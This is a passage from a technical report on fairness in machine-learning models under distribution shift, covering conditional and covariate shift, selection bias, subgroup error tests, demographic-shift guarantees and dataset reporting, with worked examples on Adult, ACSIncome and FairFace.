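In another WhyShift case, by contrast, none of the 11.2-point drop in accuracy was conditional. Liu and colleagues drew the training and test data from California but changed the mix of ages. About 80% of the training data came from people aged 25 or under, and about 80% of the test data came from older people. (One passage in the paper reverses the age groups, but the case's name, "Young→Old", fits this description.)

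The study's design guarantees this result. The researchers selected people by age, which is one of the model's inputs, so P(Y | X) is the same in both samples whatever the economy is like. They take the result as confirmation that unobserved economic factors are fairly constant within a state, but it is better evidence that the decomposition works than that Californians of different ages face similar conditions.

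Retraining may not recover all of the 11.2-point drop. Few people under 25 earn more than $50,000, so their labels are probably easy to predict. Older workers' incomes vary more, so even the best model for them would make more mistakes. The decomposition compares one model's errors on two populations. Showing how many of those errors are avoidable also requires relative regret.

### How common conditional shifts are

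The table gives the results for the seven cases that Liu and colleagues selected from WhyShift. For the last column, they trained 22 types of model with 200 settings each and compared each model's accuracy on the two populations. R² measures how well a straight line predicts accuracy on the new population from accuracy on the training population, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Task and change of population | Accuracy drop | Conditional share | R² |
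|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey over 30 minutes, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severity of road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
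| Income in California, younger to older | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The model that does best on the training population is usually a good choice for the new one if the drop comes mostly from covariate shift, but this is much less reliable if the drop comes mostly from conditional shift. R² does not fall steadily as the conditional share rises, and seven hand-picked cases cannot establish a precise relationship.

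The full benchmark has more pairs of populations, but the figures for how often conditional shift dominates are inconsistent. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues attribute 80% of large accuracy drops "primarily" to conditional shifts, a figure Namkoong repeats. Later in the paper, conditional shift accounts for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. If "primarily" means more than half, the figure should be 87.2%.

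The paper also describes these as percentages of 169 pairs with drops of more than 8 points. But its appendix shows that 169 is the number of all pairs, whatever the size of the drop, and does not give the number with large drops. The abstract of the latest version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2025), covers 172 pairs from eight datasets and calls conditional shifts "most prevalent" without giving a percentage.

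It is therefore safe to say that most of the large drops in this benchmark came mainly from conditional shift, but not to quote an exact rate, because the original 169 pairs share only six training populations and are far from independent. The pairs also compare places and years, and on the same kind of census data, Liu and colleagues found little relative regret between demographic groups. The benchmark result therefore does not imply that conditional shift causes most accuracy gaps between women and men.

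### Why even the best model can be unequal

Pfohl and colleagues argue that even the best possible model is generally more accurate for some groups than for others. If everyone in one group has a 10% chance of a high income and everyone in another has a 40% chance, the best model predicts that nobody in either group has a high income. It is right for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. Even unlimited, representative data would not change this, so equal accuracy is an unreliable sign of fairness.

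Pfohl and colleagues recommend comparing each group with a version of the whole population that resembles it in some respect, V. The evaluator weights each person by the probability of belonging to group a given V, P(A=a | V), and calculates

T_a = performance in group a − weighted performance in the whole population

If T_a is zero, differences in V are enough to explain why the group's performance differs from everyone else's. The choice of V determines what the comparison tests:

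- With V = X, the comparison matches inputs. For a model that does not use the group, T_a is zero under covariate shift between groups.
- With V = Y, it matches labels. For such a model, T_a is zero under label shift.
- With V equal to the model's predicted probability, T_a is zero if a given probability means the same thing in every group.

Matching only the inputs or only the labels is generally not enough under presentation shift, such as the shift between the students' and Census workers' digits. The method also depends on good estimates of P(A=a | V), although its weights cannot become extremely large, unlike those in some similar methods.

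A gap may be avoidable even when the result is zero. Suppose a model was trained on almost no people over 70 and makes many mistakes on them. If its errors are equally common among women and men of the same age, and women in the population are older on average, matching inputs will explain the gap between the sexes. More training data from older people could still reduce it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot distinguish a poorly fitted model from an inherent difference in difficulty. Relative regret can help distinguish them if the group has enough data to train a good comparison model.

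Explaining a gap also requires causal assumptions that the data may not settle. Pfohl and colleagues draw separate causal diagrams for when the inputs cause the label and when the label causes the inputs. In both, they attribute differences between groups to some unrecorded factor, such as exposure to poverty, rather than directly to race or sex. The true diagram for the census data is unknown, so their tests can rule out a simple explanation such as covariate shift but cannot identify the social cause of a gap.

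### Selection bias

All these comparisons can mislead if some people are systematically missing from the data. One simulation by Pfohl and colleagues keeps 80% of people with the negative label in each group, but keeps only 50% of people with the positive label in one group and 25% in the other.

Among people whose true chance of the positive label is 50%, the share with that label in the remaining data is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.40) = 38% for the first group and 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.40) = 24% for the second. A model that fits the remaining data perfectly will predict these figures. It will look perfectly calibrated for both groups on test data selected in the same way, but in the full population it will underestimate the chance of the positive label for both groups, and by more for the second.

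Selection does less damage when it depends only on the model's inputs. If age is an input, for example, collecting too few young people does not change P(Y | X), so a well-fitted model remains correct for the full population, although its average accuracy may change. When selection depends on both the label and the group, researchers need outside knowledge of how people entered the data to detect the problem.

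Adult has a mild version of this problem. Its filter removes people with incomes of $100 or less, all of whom have the negative label. If it removes a larger share of women than of men, a model trained on Adult will overestimate women's chances of a high income when applied to people the filter would have excluded. This error does not arise in a population that passes the same filter.

### Bias and variance in subgroup errors

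An average error rate combines consistent mistakes in one direction with mistakes that vary from person to person. *FairTree* separates the two using residuals, which are the model's prediction for each person minus the true value. Groups differ in bias if their average residuals differ, and in variance if their residuals are more or less spread out around those averages.

For a numerical attribute such as age, the fluctuation test sorts people by age and keeps a running sum of the differences between each residual and the average residual. If the bias is the same at every age, the sum stays near zero. A sum far from zero suggests that the bias changes with age, and the age where the sum is farthest from zero suggests where to divide the group. The method then repeats the test with squared residuals to look for a change in variance.

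The paper demonstrates this on Adult with a random forest that was 85.5% accurate. Predictions for people under 25 were raised by 0.35, and random noise was added to those for people working more than 55 hours a week. Both the fluctuation test and the permutation test detected the two changes, and neither flagged a shuffled version of age. They also found that errors varied with education, which had not been altered.

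The tests were less successful at identifying the type of error. The permutation test correctly classified the change for young people as bias and the one for long hours as variance, while the fluctuation test classified each change as both bias and variance. The fluctuation test had done better in the paper's simulations with 500 examples, where it identified pure bias in 89% of runs, compared with 47% for the permutation test. The author suggests that Adult is so large that even minor differences become statistically significant.

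The demonstration did not test sex or race, so it provides no evidence about those groups. Another simulation shows why such a test would need care. In it, an essay-scoring system penalises one topic, and boys and girls tend to choose different topics. The fluctuation test found a problem in every run but identified the right cause in only 66% of runs.

On a yes-or-no label, the variance result also depends on the base rate. If a model predicts a group's base rate, p, for every member of the group, its residuals have variance p(1 − p). In Adult this is 0.21 for men and 0.10 for women, so a model that used only sex would have about twice the variance for men without treating them any worse. *FairTree* recommends better or additional data for a group with high variance, but this will not help if the variance reflects real uncertainty about people's incomes.

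### Matching the remedy to the cause

In WhyShift, general-purpose training methods were a poor substitute for diagnosing why a model did worse. Methods for fairness and for imbalanced data performed about as well as ordinary XGBoost. Distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among a range of possible populations, performed well in some cases and poorly in others. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* tested 45 methods and found robust ones no better than ordinary ones. Choosing a model's settings with a small labelled sample from the new population did help both robust methods and tree-based models.

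Two other papers on tabular data discuss more specific remedies. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) suggests that making models more robust to label shift could narrow the accuracy gap between populations. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses labelled examples from the new population to adapt a model to conditional shift.

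If P(Y | X) differs between groups and the law allows it, giving the model each person's group can improve its predictions, but this is not always enough. On ACSIncome, Pfohl and colleagues found that predicted probabilities had a different meaning for the small "Other" group than for other groups. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for each group did.

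The table applies only if the gap is too large to be due to chance. Several causes can be present at once, so evidence for one rarely rules out the others.

| Cause of the gap | Evidence for it | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The group's labels are hard for any model to predict | Low relative regret, including with log loss | More informative features, or less reliance on the model's decisions |
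| The training data contain too few of the harder inputs that both populations share | Error rises from P to S on P's own examples | Give those examples more weight |
| The group has inputs that the training data lack | Error rises from S to Q on Q's own examples | Collect and label examples of those inputs |
| A missing feature affects the label | Large conditional part, which shrinks when the feature is added while log loss improves | Add the feature |
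| P(Y \| X) differs for an unknown reason | Large conditional part, or better log loss when the model knows the group | Label examples where the two populations' models disagree, or train separate models |
| Label shift between groups | Matching labels removes the gap for a model that does not use the group | Adjust the probabilities to each group's base rate |
| Predictions are consistently too high or too low for the group | Average residual differs from zero | Recalibrate the model for that group, or change the training objective |
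| The data exclude people according to label and group | Records of how people entered the data | Sample the missing people, or reweight if the selection rates are known |

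## Testing a model when the population changes

A remedy that closes a gap on today's data may fail when the population changes. To test this, researchers need test data that differ from the training data in a known way. They can resample an existing dataset to change the mix of groups, or the base rates within groups, while keeping everything else the same. Data from another year, place or collection are more realistic, but they differ in many ways at once, which makes the cause of a failure harder to identify.

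### Changing only the mix of groups

A researcher can change the share of women in Adult's test set by sampling women and men separately and combining them in the chosen proportion. Each group is still a random sample of the same group in Adult, so this is a pure group-mix shift.

For a model that has finished training, the mixture formula limits how far the overall error can move. Let πₐ be group a's share of the old population, π′ₐ its share of the new one, and Rₐ the model's error in the group. Then

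new error − old error = Σₐ (π′ₐ − πₐ) · Rₐ

Some groups gain share and others lose it. Because the shares sum to 1, the total gain equals the total loss, and both equal the TV between the two mixes. The average error of the groups that gain is at most the highest group error, R_max, and the average error of the groups that lose is at least the lowest, R_min. Therefore

|new error − old error| ≤ TV(π, π′) · (R_max − R_min)

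Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) prove this bound in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* and show that its two sides are equal when there are two groups.

For example, Ding and colleagues' logistic regression misclassifies 7.3% of the women in Adult and an estimated 18.8% of the men, a difference of 11.5 percentage points.

| Share of women | TV from Adult's mix | Change in error | Overall error |
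|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.232 | +2.7 points | 17.7% |
| 33.2%, as in Adult | 0 | 0 | 15.0% |
| 50% | 0.168 | −1.9 points | 13.1% |
| 80% | 0.468 | −5.4 points | 9.6% |

The overall error nearly halves between the first row and the last, although the model makes exactly the same prediction for each person.

With three or more groups, the real change can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose a model's error rates on three groups are 5%, 10% and 20%, and a fifth of the population moves from the first group to the second. The bound is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, but the overall error rate rises by only 1 point because the group with the highest error rate has not grown.

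If the error on new data has changed by more than the bound allows, and chance would not explain the excess, the data within at least one group must have changed too.

Changing the share of women in a population does not affect a fixed model's true positive rate for women or the fraction of women it predicts as positive. Any gap between women and men in these rates therefore stays the same. The gap can change if the mix of some other attribute changes, and Shifty, described below, addresses that case.

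### Training on too few women

The bound applies to a fixed model, but the mix of groups in the training data also affects what a model learns. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) measured this effect on Adult. They trained a logistic regression on five numeric columns, including age, years of education and hours worked per week. Women made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training rows and half of the test rows.

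With ordinary training, the model was 82.8% accurate when women made up 10% of the training data and 82.9% accurate when they made up 30%. Giving women the same total weight as men during training raised accuracy only to 83.0% or 83.1%. The shortage of women therefore reduced accuracy very little, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a model trained on white men makes few extra errors on non-white women. Here too, an accurate model can still have large errors in its predicted probabilities.

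Enforcing demographic parity lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, to about 78.5%. In a population that is half women, about 21% of people have incomes above $50,000, so a program that always answers "below" is about 79% accurate, slightly better than the constrained model. That program also satisfies demographic parity perfectly. Parity therefore requires a loss of no more than about four points, less than the 4.6 that Asiaee and Aryan call "the true price of demographic parity on this data".

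Correcting the mix by weighting can backfire when the training data contain very few women. With 500 training rows and 1% women, five women carry as much weight as 495 men, so one unusual woman can alter the whole model. In this setting full weighting gave 81.3% accuracy, compared with 82.1% for ordinary training. Asiaee and Aryan recommend a compromise in which women's total weight in training is

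λ = (1 − γ) · share in the new population + γ · share in the training data

γ, a number between 0 and 1, was chosen by testing several values on held-out data. The compromise was 82.3% accurate, only slightly better than doing nothing.

The paper also warns that a fairness method can seem to improve accuracy because the ordinary model it is compared with was trained on the wrong demographic mix. This is possible in principle, but the demonstration on Adult is doubtful. With 1,000 training rows and 5% women, enforcing parity gave 76.2% accuracy, ordinary training 74.8% and the compromise 77.5%. In another experiment in the paper, with the same number of rows but only 1% women, ordinary training gave 82.3%. A greater shortage of women should not raise accuracy by 7.5 points. Always predicting the same answer is also more accurate than all three methods in the demonstration.

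### What Shifty guarantees

A model's fairness between women and men can change when the population's mix of another attribute changes, such as where people live. Suppose a model gives a positive prediction to 20% of men everywhere, 20% of women in cities and 10% of women in the countryside. If 10% of both sexes live in the countryside, women's overall rate is 19%, one percentage point below men's. If 60% do, women's rate is 14%, six points below men's.

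Shifty, a family of training algorithms from 2022, is designed for this situation. The user names the attribute whose mix will change and gives either its new shares or a range for each share. Labels from the new population are unnecessary, but the data for each value of the attribute must stay the same. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, describe the approach as reweighting combined with a fairness test:

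1. Train a candidate model.
2. Reweight held-out examples to match the new mix. In the example above, people in the countryside would get a weight of 60/10 = 6 and people in cities a weight of 40/90 = 0.44.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the fairness violation in the reweighted data. If the user gave ranges, use the worst mix within them.
4. Return the model if the limit is within the permitted violation. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

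Suppose the user permits a gap of 5 points. At 40% countryside, the gap in the example is 4 points, but the margin of error is 1.5 points, so the upper limit is 5.5 and the model fails the test. More data would narrow the margin and could let the same model pass. A wider range of possible mixes makes the test harder to pass because it includes worse cases.

Shifty guarantees, with high confidence, that a model it returns will meet the chosen constraint in the new population. The guarantee does not cover changes within the groups, such as a rise in women's pay in the countryside. Shifty may also return no model.

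In *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiments on Adult and a Brazilian dataset, which took 80 hours of computing. Their results supported the fairness guarantee whether or not the new demographic mix was known, but they could not verify the original claim that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data. Shifty and the competing methods used different classifiers and fitted them differently, so either could explain a difference in accuracy. The original paper also showed its results only as charts, which made exact comparison difficult.

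A second team, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), published *A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"* with the tag "[¬Re]", which the journal ReScience C uses for unsuccessful replications. The guarantee follows from statistical theory if its assumptions hold, so the main open question is how much it reduces accuracy.

### Changing base rates within groups

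The share of people with the positive label can also change by a different amount in each group. For example, a disease may become more common only among older people. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies the case where P(Y | A=a) changes but P(X | Y, A=a) does not, which is label shift within each group.

In Adult, a researcher can change the share of high earners within each sex by sampling high and low earners at different rates. For example, keeping all 1,769 high-earning women and a random 7,076 of the others raises the share of high earners among women from 10.9% to 20%. Because the low-earning women are chosen at random, this does not systematically change the characteristics of women in either income group.

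Asiaee and Aryan prove that a fixed model's true and false positive rates stay the same in every group under this shift. Both rates are calculated among people with the same true label, and the shift changes only the number of such people. It therefore doesn't affect how well the model satisfies equal opportunity or equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

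Demographic parity has no such protection, because a group's share of positive predictions depends on its base rate:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in every group, can also change. The logistic regression that Le Quy and colleagues trained on Adult shows the size of these effects. It gives a positive prediction to 31.9% of high-earning women and 4.8% of other women. It gives one to 13.3% of men, whose base rate is 31.2%, and 71% of those predictions are correct.

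| Women's base rate | Women's positive predictions | Difference from men | Women's positive predictions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4%, as in Adult's complete rows | 7.9% | 5.4 points | 46% |
| 20% | 10.2% | 3.1 points | 62% |
| 31.2%, the same as men's | 13.3% | 0.1 points | 75% |

The violation of demographic parity almost disappears in the last row, although the model and its true positive rate for women are the same in every row. If demographic parity improves over time, the cause may therefore be a change in incomes rather than in the model.

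The change can equally go the other way. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift only in special cases. One is a model whose predictions are unrelated to the label within each group. The other is a shift that changes both groups' rates of positive predictions by the same amount, so that

(change in base rate of group a) × (TPRₐ − FPRₐ) = (change in base rate of group b) × (TPR_b − FPR_b)

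where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In Le Quy and colleagues' model, TPR minus FPR is 0.271 for women and 0.244 for men. A rise of 10 points in men's base rate would need a rise of 9 points in women's to keep the gap constant. A remark in the paper suggests that parity also survives if both base rates change by the same proportion, but this does not follow from the formula. Doubling both base rates would raise positive predictions by 3.1 points for women and 7.6 points for men.

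If P(X | Y, A) is stable, researchers can estimate the new base rates without new labels. They count the model's positive predictions in the new population and correct the count for the model's error rates, as they would correct a face classifier's estimate of a group's share. Asiaee and Aryan use similar estimates to adjust the model's probabilities, then choose a threshold for each group that restores demographic parity. When a model separates the labels poorly, a small error in the share of positive predictions becomes a large error in the base rate. If TPR and FPR differ by 0.271, for example, an error of one percentage point becomes an error of 3.7 points.

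The assumption is more plausible for illness than for income. If women's pay rises, many of the new high earners will be women who used to earn slightly less than $50,000. They may have less education or work shorter hours than the women already above that threshold. If so, P(X | Y=1, A) changes, and so does the true positive rate. Resampled Adult data satisfy the assumption by design, so they cannot show whether a real rise in pay would satisfy it too.

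### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. Given a new table of labelled rows, it predicts the labels of further rows without retraining. Kim and colleagues tested several such models in October 2026, mainly TabPFN-3. They define a group by an attribute together with the label, such as high-earning women. If the mix of these groups changes while the data within each group stay the same, the result is the group-specific label shift described above, except that the share of women may also change.

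The simulation has a binary attribute, a binary label and two numerical features. The attribute and label together define four groups. In the training data, the attribute matches the label 90% of the time, so the two matching groups each make up 45% of the rows and the other two 5% each. In the test data, each group makes up 25%. TabPFN's average accuracy over the four groups was about 66%, and its accuracy on the worst group was about 31%.

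The bound gives an estimate of how much accuracy falls under this change of mix. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.4. For the average to reach 66% when accuracy on the small groups is near 31%, accuracy on the large groups must be close to 100%. Overall accuracy therefore falls by roughly 25 points when the population changes from one like the training data to the balanced one. TabPFN was no more accurate on the small groups in the original mix, but they made up only a tenth of that population, so they lowered the average less.

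Worst-group accuracy is useful because overall accuracy cannot fall below it if only the mix of groups changes.

On real data, Kim and colleagues calculated worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test sets without resampling them. For Adult, they calculated it separately for marital status, race and sex, then averaged the three results. They also tested their own method, DR-TFM, which retrains only the 0.016% of TabPFN's parameters that control how much attention the model gives to each labelled row when making a prediction. One version of DR-TFM finds clusters of similar rows within each label and increases the weight of clusters with high error. The other makes predictions from several subsets of the training data and prepares the model for the worst mixture of them.

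| Model | Average over groups, Adult | Worst group, Adult |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 75.3% | 49.2% |
| XGBoost | 77.1% | 52.6% |
| DR-TFM with clusters | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| DR-TFM with subsets | 79.8% | 67.4% |

TabPFN did slightly worse than XGBoost, an older method, on both measures, so pretraining on many tables did not protect the worst-performing groups. DR-TFM raised worst-group accuracy by at least 18 points. The cluster version, when applied to four other foundation models, raised average worst-group accuracy across Adult and four other tables by 15 to 22 points.

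These figures give high earners and low earners equal weight, although three quarters of the people in Adult are low earners. A method that finds more high earners but mislabels more low earners can therefore raise both columns of the table while lowering ordinary accuracy.

### From Adult to the census data of 2014 and 2015

Testing on newer census data can show how twenty years of economic change affect a model trained on Adult, which resampling cannot. In *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained models on Adult and tested them on census data from 2014 and 2015, obtained through folktables. They compared ordinary training with three fairness methods. AdvDebias and LAFTR both train the model against a second model that predicts each person's sex. CUMA, the researchers' own method, is also designed to make the model equally sensitive to small changes for women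 and men.

The table shows the violation of equalised odds, measured here as the gap between women and men in true positive rate plus the gap in false positive rate.

| Method | Adult test set | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.5 points | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| LAFTR | 12.0 points | 14.0 points | 14.8 points |
| AdvDebias | 5.9 points | 8.3 points | 10.2 points |
| CUMA | 4.8 points | 6.3 points | 8.2 points |

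LAFTR's advantage over ordinary training had disappeared by 2015. AdvDebias and CUMA kept part of theirs, although another table in the paper lists 12.4 points for AdvDebias in 2015. The paper reports accuracy only on the Adult test set, where all four methods score between 85% and 86%, so the change in accuracy over the twenty years is unknown.

The three fairness methods' violations of equalised odds rose by about 3 to 4 points. The theorem on group-specific label shift implies that each method's violation would have stayed the same, apart from chance, if only the base rates of women and men had changed, so P(X | Y, A) has probably changed as well.

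Time is only one possible cause of a difference in a model's results between Adult and folktables. The two datasets draw on different surveys and define income differently, and $50,000 is lower in the income distribution than it was in 1994. Testing a model on the 1994 reconstruction and on later years of the same survey, with the income threshold set at the same percentile, would better isolate the effect of time.

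### From one state to another

Kim and colleagues also trained models on ACSIncome data from one state and tested them on data from another. The groups combine income with race or sex, and the table gives averages over the two attributes.

| Training state → test state | TabPFN, average over groups | TabPFN, worst group | DR-TFM with clusters, worst group | DR-TFM with subsets, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
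| Arizona → Arizona | 78.2% | 59.9% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| Michigan → Arizona | 76.8% | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| Massachusetts → Massachusetts | 83.0% | 77.0% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
| Arizona → Massachusetts | 78.0% | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Michigan → Michigan | 77.7% | 63.5% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Massachusetts → Michigan | 79.7% | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |

Training a model on data from the state where it is tested does not always give better worst-group accuracy. TabPFN's worst-group accuracy in Massachusetts is 15 points lower when it is trained on data from Arizona than on data from Massachusetts. In Michigan, however, it is 8 points higher when the model is trained on data from Massachusetts than on data from Michigan.

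Base rates are a likely reason. Massachusetts has higher incomes than the other two states, so a model trained there probably predicts "above $50,000" more often. It would then correctly identify more high earners in any state than a model trained in Arizona, and high earners probably make up the worst groups. If base rates are the reason, adjusting the probabilities to the new state's base rate should remove much of the difference. The adjustment could lower worst-group accuracy in Michigan while raising overall accuracy there.

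An and colleagues trained a model on data from California to treat women and men equally, then tested it on data from every other state. In their charts, the model became less fair outside California. Their method, described in the next subsection, reduced unfairness in most states and slightly improved accuracy.

### From UTKFace to FairFace

An and colleagues ran a similar test with photographs. They trained gender classifiers on UTKFace, tested them on FairFace, and measured fairness between race groups. They measured violation of equalised odds by averaging two gaps, whereas Wang, Hong and colleagues added the gaps for Adult, so 5 points in the table below is equivalent to 10 points in the Adult results.

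| Method | Accuracy, UTKFace | Violation, UTKFace | Accuracy, FairFace | Violation, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.9% | 4.8 points | 74.5% | 9.9 points |
| LAFTR | 93.2% | 2.4 points | 74.4% | 9.8 points |
| CFair | 92.5% | 4.8 points | 73.5% | 7.3 points |
| CFair with DANN | 90.9% | 4.4 points | 74.6% | 5.3 points |
| LAFTR with FixMatch | 96.6% | 2.2 points | 83.9% | 9.3 points |
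| LAFTR with fair consistency | 96.1% | 2.6 points | 85.5% | 5.7 points |

The first three methods train only on UTKFace. With ordinary training, accuracy was 18 points lower on FairFace than on UTKFace, and the fairness violation was twice as large. LAFTR halved the violation on UTKFace but made no difference on FairFace.

The last three methods also learn from FairFace images without gender labels. DANN is meant to make the two datasets indistinguishable to the model. FixMatch trains the model to give the same answer for a picture and an altered copy of it. This raised accuracy on FairFace by nearly 10 points but hardly reduced the violation, because the model became more consistent for some groups than for others. Fair consistency, An and colleagues' method, gives more weight to groups in which the model has few confident answers. It kept the gain in accuracy and cut the violation to 5.7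 points.

A change in the mix of groups cannot by itself explain the drop in accuracy. An and colleagues measure fairness across four groups, each a combination of gender and one of two race categories. If only the mix of these groups had changed, an error of 25.5% on FairFace would mean that at least one group had an error that high on UTKFace. The fairness violation on UTKFace averages 4.8 points, so the two race categories of the same gender differ by at most 9.6 points, and the other category would have an error of at least 15.9%. That gender's errors alone would then push the overall UTKFace error above the actual 7.2%, unless the gender made up less than 45% of the test images.

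The pictures within the groups, or their labels, must therefore differ between the datasets. FairFace has many small faces from ordinary photographs, and its annotators may draw the line between race categories differently from UTKFace's. A test that moves from one dataset to the other changes the photographs, the labelling and the people together. Having one team of annotators relabel a sample from both would at least show how much of the change comes from the labels.

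The *Face4FairShifts* benchmark (2025) allows a more controlled comparison. It has 100,000 face images in four visually distinct domains, all annotated for the same 14 demographic and facial attributes. This avoids the mismatch between UTKFace's categories and FairFace's, although the domains may still contain different people.

### Whether the type of shift explains the disagreements

An and colleagues conclude that data from a new source are harder to handle than a new mix of familiar data. Their clearest evidence comes from computer-generated pictures of objects, where the task is to name the shape and the groups are colours. In one test, most training objects were small and most test objects were large. In another, most red objects were cubes in training and capsules in the test. A model trained with LAFTR stayed accurate and fair in both. It failed when all test objects were large, because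 it had been trained only on small ones.

LAFTR's other results fit this pattern. It handled a new mix of objects but lost its advantage on two new sources, the 2015 census data and FairFace. Yet AdvDebias kept some of its advantage on the same census data. On FairFace, CFair was fairer than ordinary training, although it had no advantage on UTKFace. The type of shift therefore does not explain why some methods do better than others on a new source.

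A change in the mix of groups can also hurt a model's performance. When Asiaee and Aryan changed the share of women in Adult, it made almost no difference, but in Kim and colleagues' simulation TabPFN's score fell by about 25 points. The effect depends on whether the model relies on a feature whose relation to the label changes with the mix. In the simulation, one feature reveals the attribute and would predict the label with 88% accuracy in the training data, while the other reflects the label and would reach only 80%. A model is therefore likely to rely on the first feature, which becomes useless when the groups are equal in size. In An and colleagues' images, the shape is always visible, so a model can classify them without using colour.

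The type of shift is an equally poor predictor of when DR-TFM helps. Both versions improved worst-group accuracy in four of the six state comparisons and reduced it in the other two. Those two both used training data from Massachusetts, but one tested on the same state and the other on a different state. TabPFN's worst-group accuracy was already above 70% in these two comparisons, so DR-TFM had less to correct than in the other four, where TabPFN scored below 64%. DR-TFM's success depended more on how unequal TabPFN's accuracy was between groups than on whether the population had changed.

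## Reporting the composition and the shift

To check a fairness result, a reader needs to know which rows the researchers used, how they formed the groups and what changed between training and test. The dataset's name is not enough to identify the rows. Four papers report four different sizes for Adult. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) uses all 48,842 rows, and *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) uses the 45,222 complete ones. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) uses only the training file, which has 32,561 rows. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) lists 30,162 rows, probably the same training file without its incomplete rows.

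### A checklist

A report that another person can check needs eight items:

1. The dataset's version and filters, with the number of rows before and after each filter and the number that each group lost.
2. The source of each demographic label: the person's own answer, an observer's impression, a classifier's prediction or an administrative record.
3. Counts by group, by intersectional cell and by target label within each, for the training and test data separately.
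4. Base rates and label overlap, with intervals.
5. The method behind any distance between inputs, including the classifier or formula, the columns and, for images, the embedding.
6. Results for each group beside those of a constant answer, with intervals and true positive rates.
7. The type of shift tested and the two populations compared.
8. The cells that are too small to judge, and the rule for deciding this.

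*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) covers the first item well. It names the revision of the public files, counts 1,000,000 records, and reports that sex, age and province have no missing values. It also explains that each record contains seven descriptions, which is why the dataset's documentation counts seven million personas.

Reporting the second item can expose errors as well as doubts. In German Credit, a dataset of bank loans from the 1970s, women who are or were married share a code with single men, so nobody can recover every applicant's sex. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found that 10 of 22 papers using the dataset claimed to have done so. These papers stated what they did, so readers can spot the mistake.

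### Adult and FairFace, filled in

The Adult example uses the complete rows and the logistic regression that Le Quy and colleagues trained.

| Item | Adult, with income above $50,000 as the target |
|---|---|
| Version and filters | UCI file from the 1994 survey, training and test rows combined; workers over 16 with incomes above $100; removing incomplete rows cost 9.2% of women and 6.5% of men |
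| Source of labels | Survey answers |
| Counts | 14,695 women, 1,669 of them above the threshold; 30,527 men, 9,539 above it; race categories from 353 to 38,903 people; ten cells of sex by race still to count |
| Base rates and label overlap | Women 11.4% (10.8% to 11.9%); men 31.2% (30.7% to 31.8%); overlap 0.801 (0.794 to 0.808) |
| Input distance | A rule using only the "relationship" column puts feature overlap at or below about 0.40 |
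| Results | Women 88.0% accurate, constant answer 88.6%; men 74.2%, constant answer 68.8%; true positive rates 31.9% and 30.1% |
| Shift tested | None; training and test rows come from the same survey |
| Too small to judge | At least one sex among American Indians and at least one in the "Other" category |

The last row follows from the counts by race. The file has 53 high earners in the American Indian category and 45 in the "Other" category. In each group, the sex with fewer high earners therefore has at most 26 and 22 respectively. With 26 positive examples, Roy and colleagues' rule of thumb gives a minimum detectable gap of about 36 percentage points, and a test set would contain only some of those 26.

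Published tables do not always supply the missing cells. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) crosses sex with race for the same 45,222 rows, but merges everyone who is not white into one group. A researcher would have to count the ten cells from the file and add intervals for the model's results, based on the number of test rows in each group. The intervals in the table are probably slightly too narrow, because they treat people as independent but the survey samples households.

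The FairFace example uses gender as the target and race as the main grouping.

| Item | FairFace, with gender as the target |
|---|---|
| Version and filters | Public files with 86,744 training and 10,954 validation images; the makers discarded faces on which workers could not agree |
| Source of labels | Perceived race, gender and age, by majority vote of Mechanical Turk workers; individual votes not released |
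| Counts (training) | From 9,216 Middle Eastern to 16,527 White faces; 25,598 people aged 20 to 29 and 842 over 70; 126 cells of 22 to 2,972 images |
| Base rates and label overlap | 53% male overall; overlap between White and East Asian faces 0.974 (0.962 to 0.985) |
| Input distance | Not measured |
| Results | 95.0% of women and 95.9% of men correct on images from other sources; always answering "man" gives 0% and 100%; Middle Eastern men 99.1%, East Asian men 87.3% |
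| Shift tested | A new source (Twitter, news and protest photographs), which changes people and pictures together |
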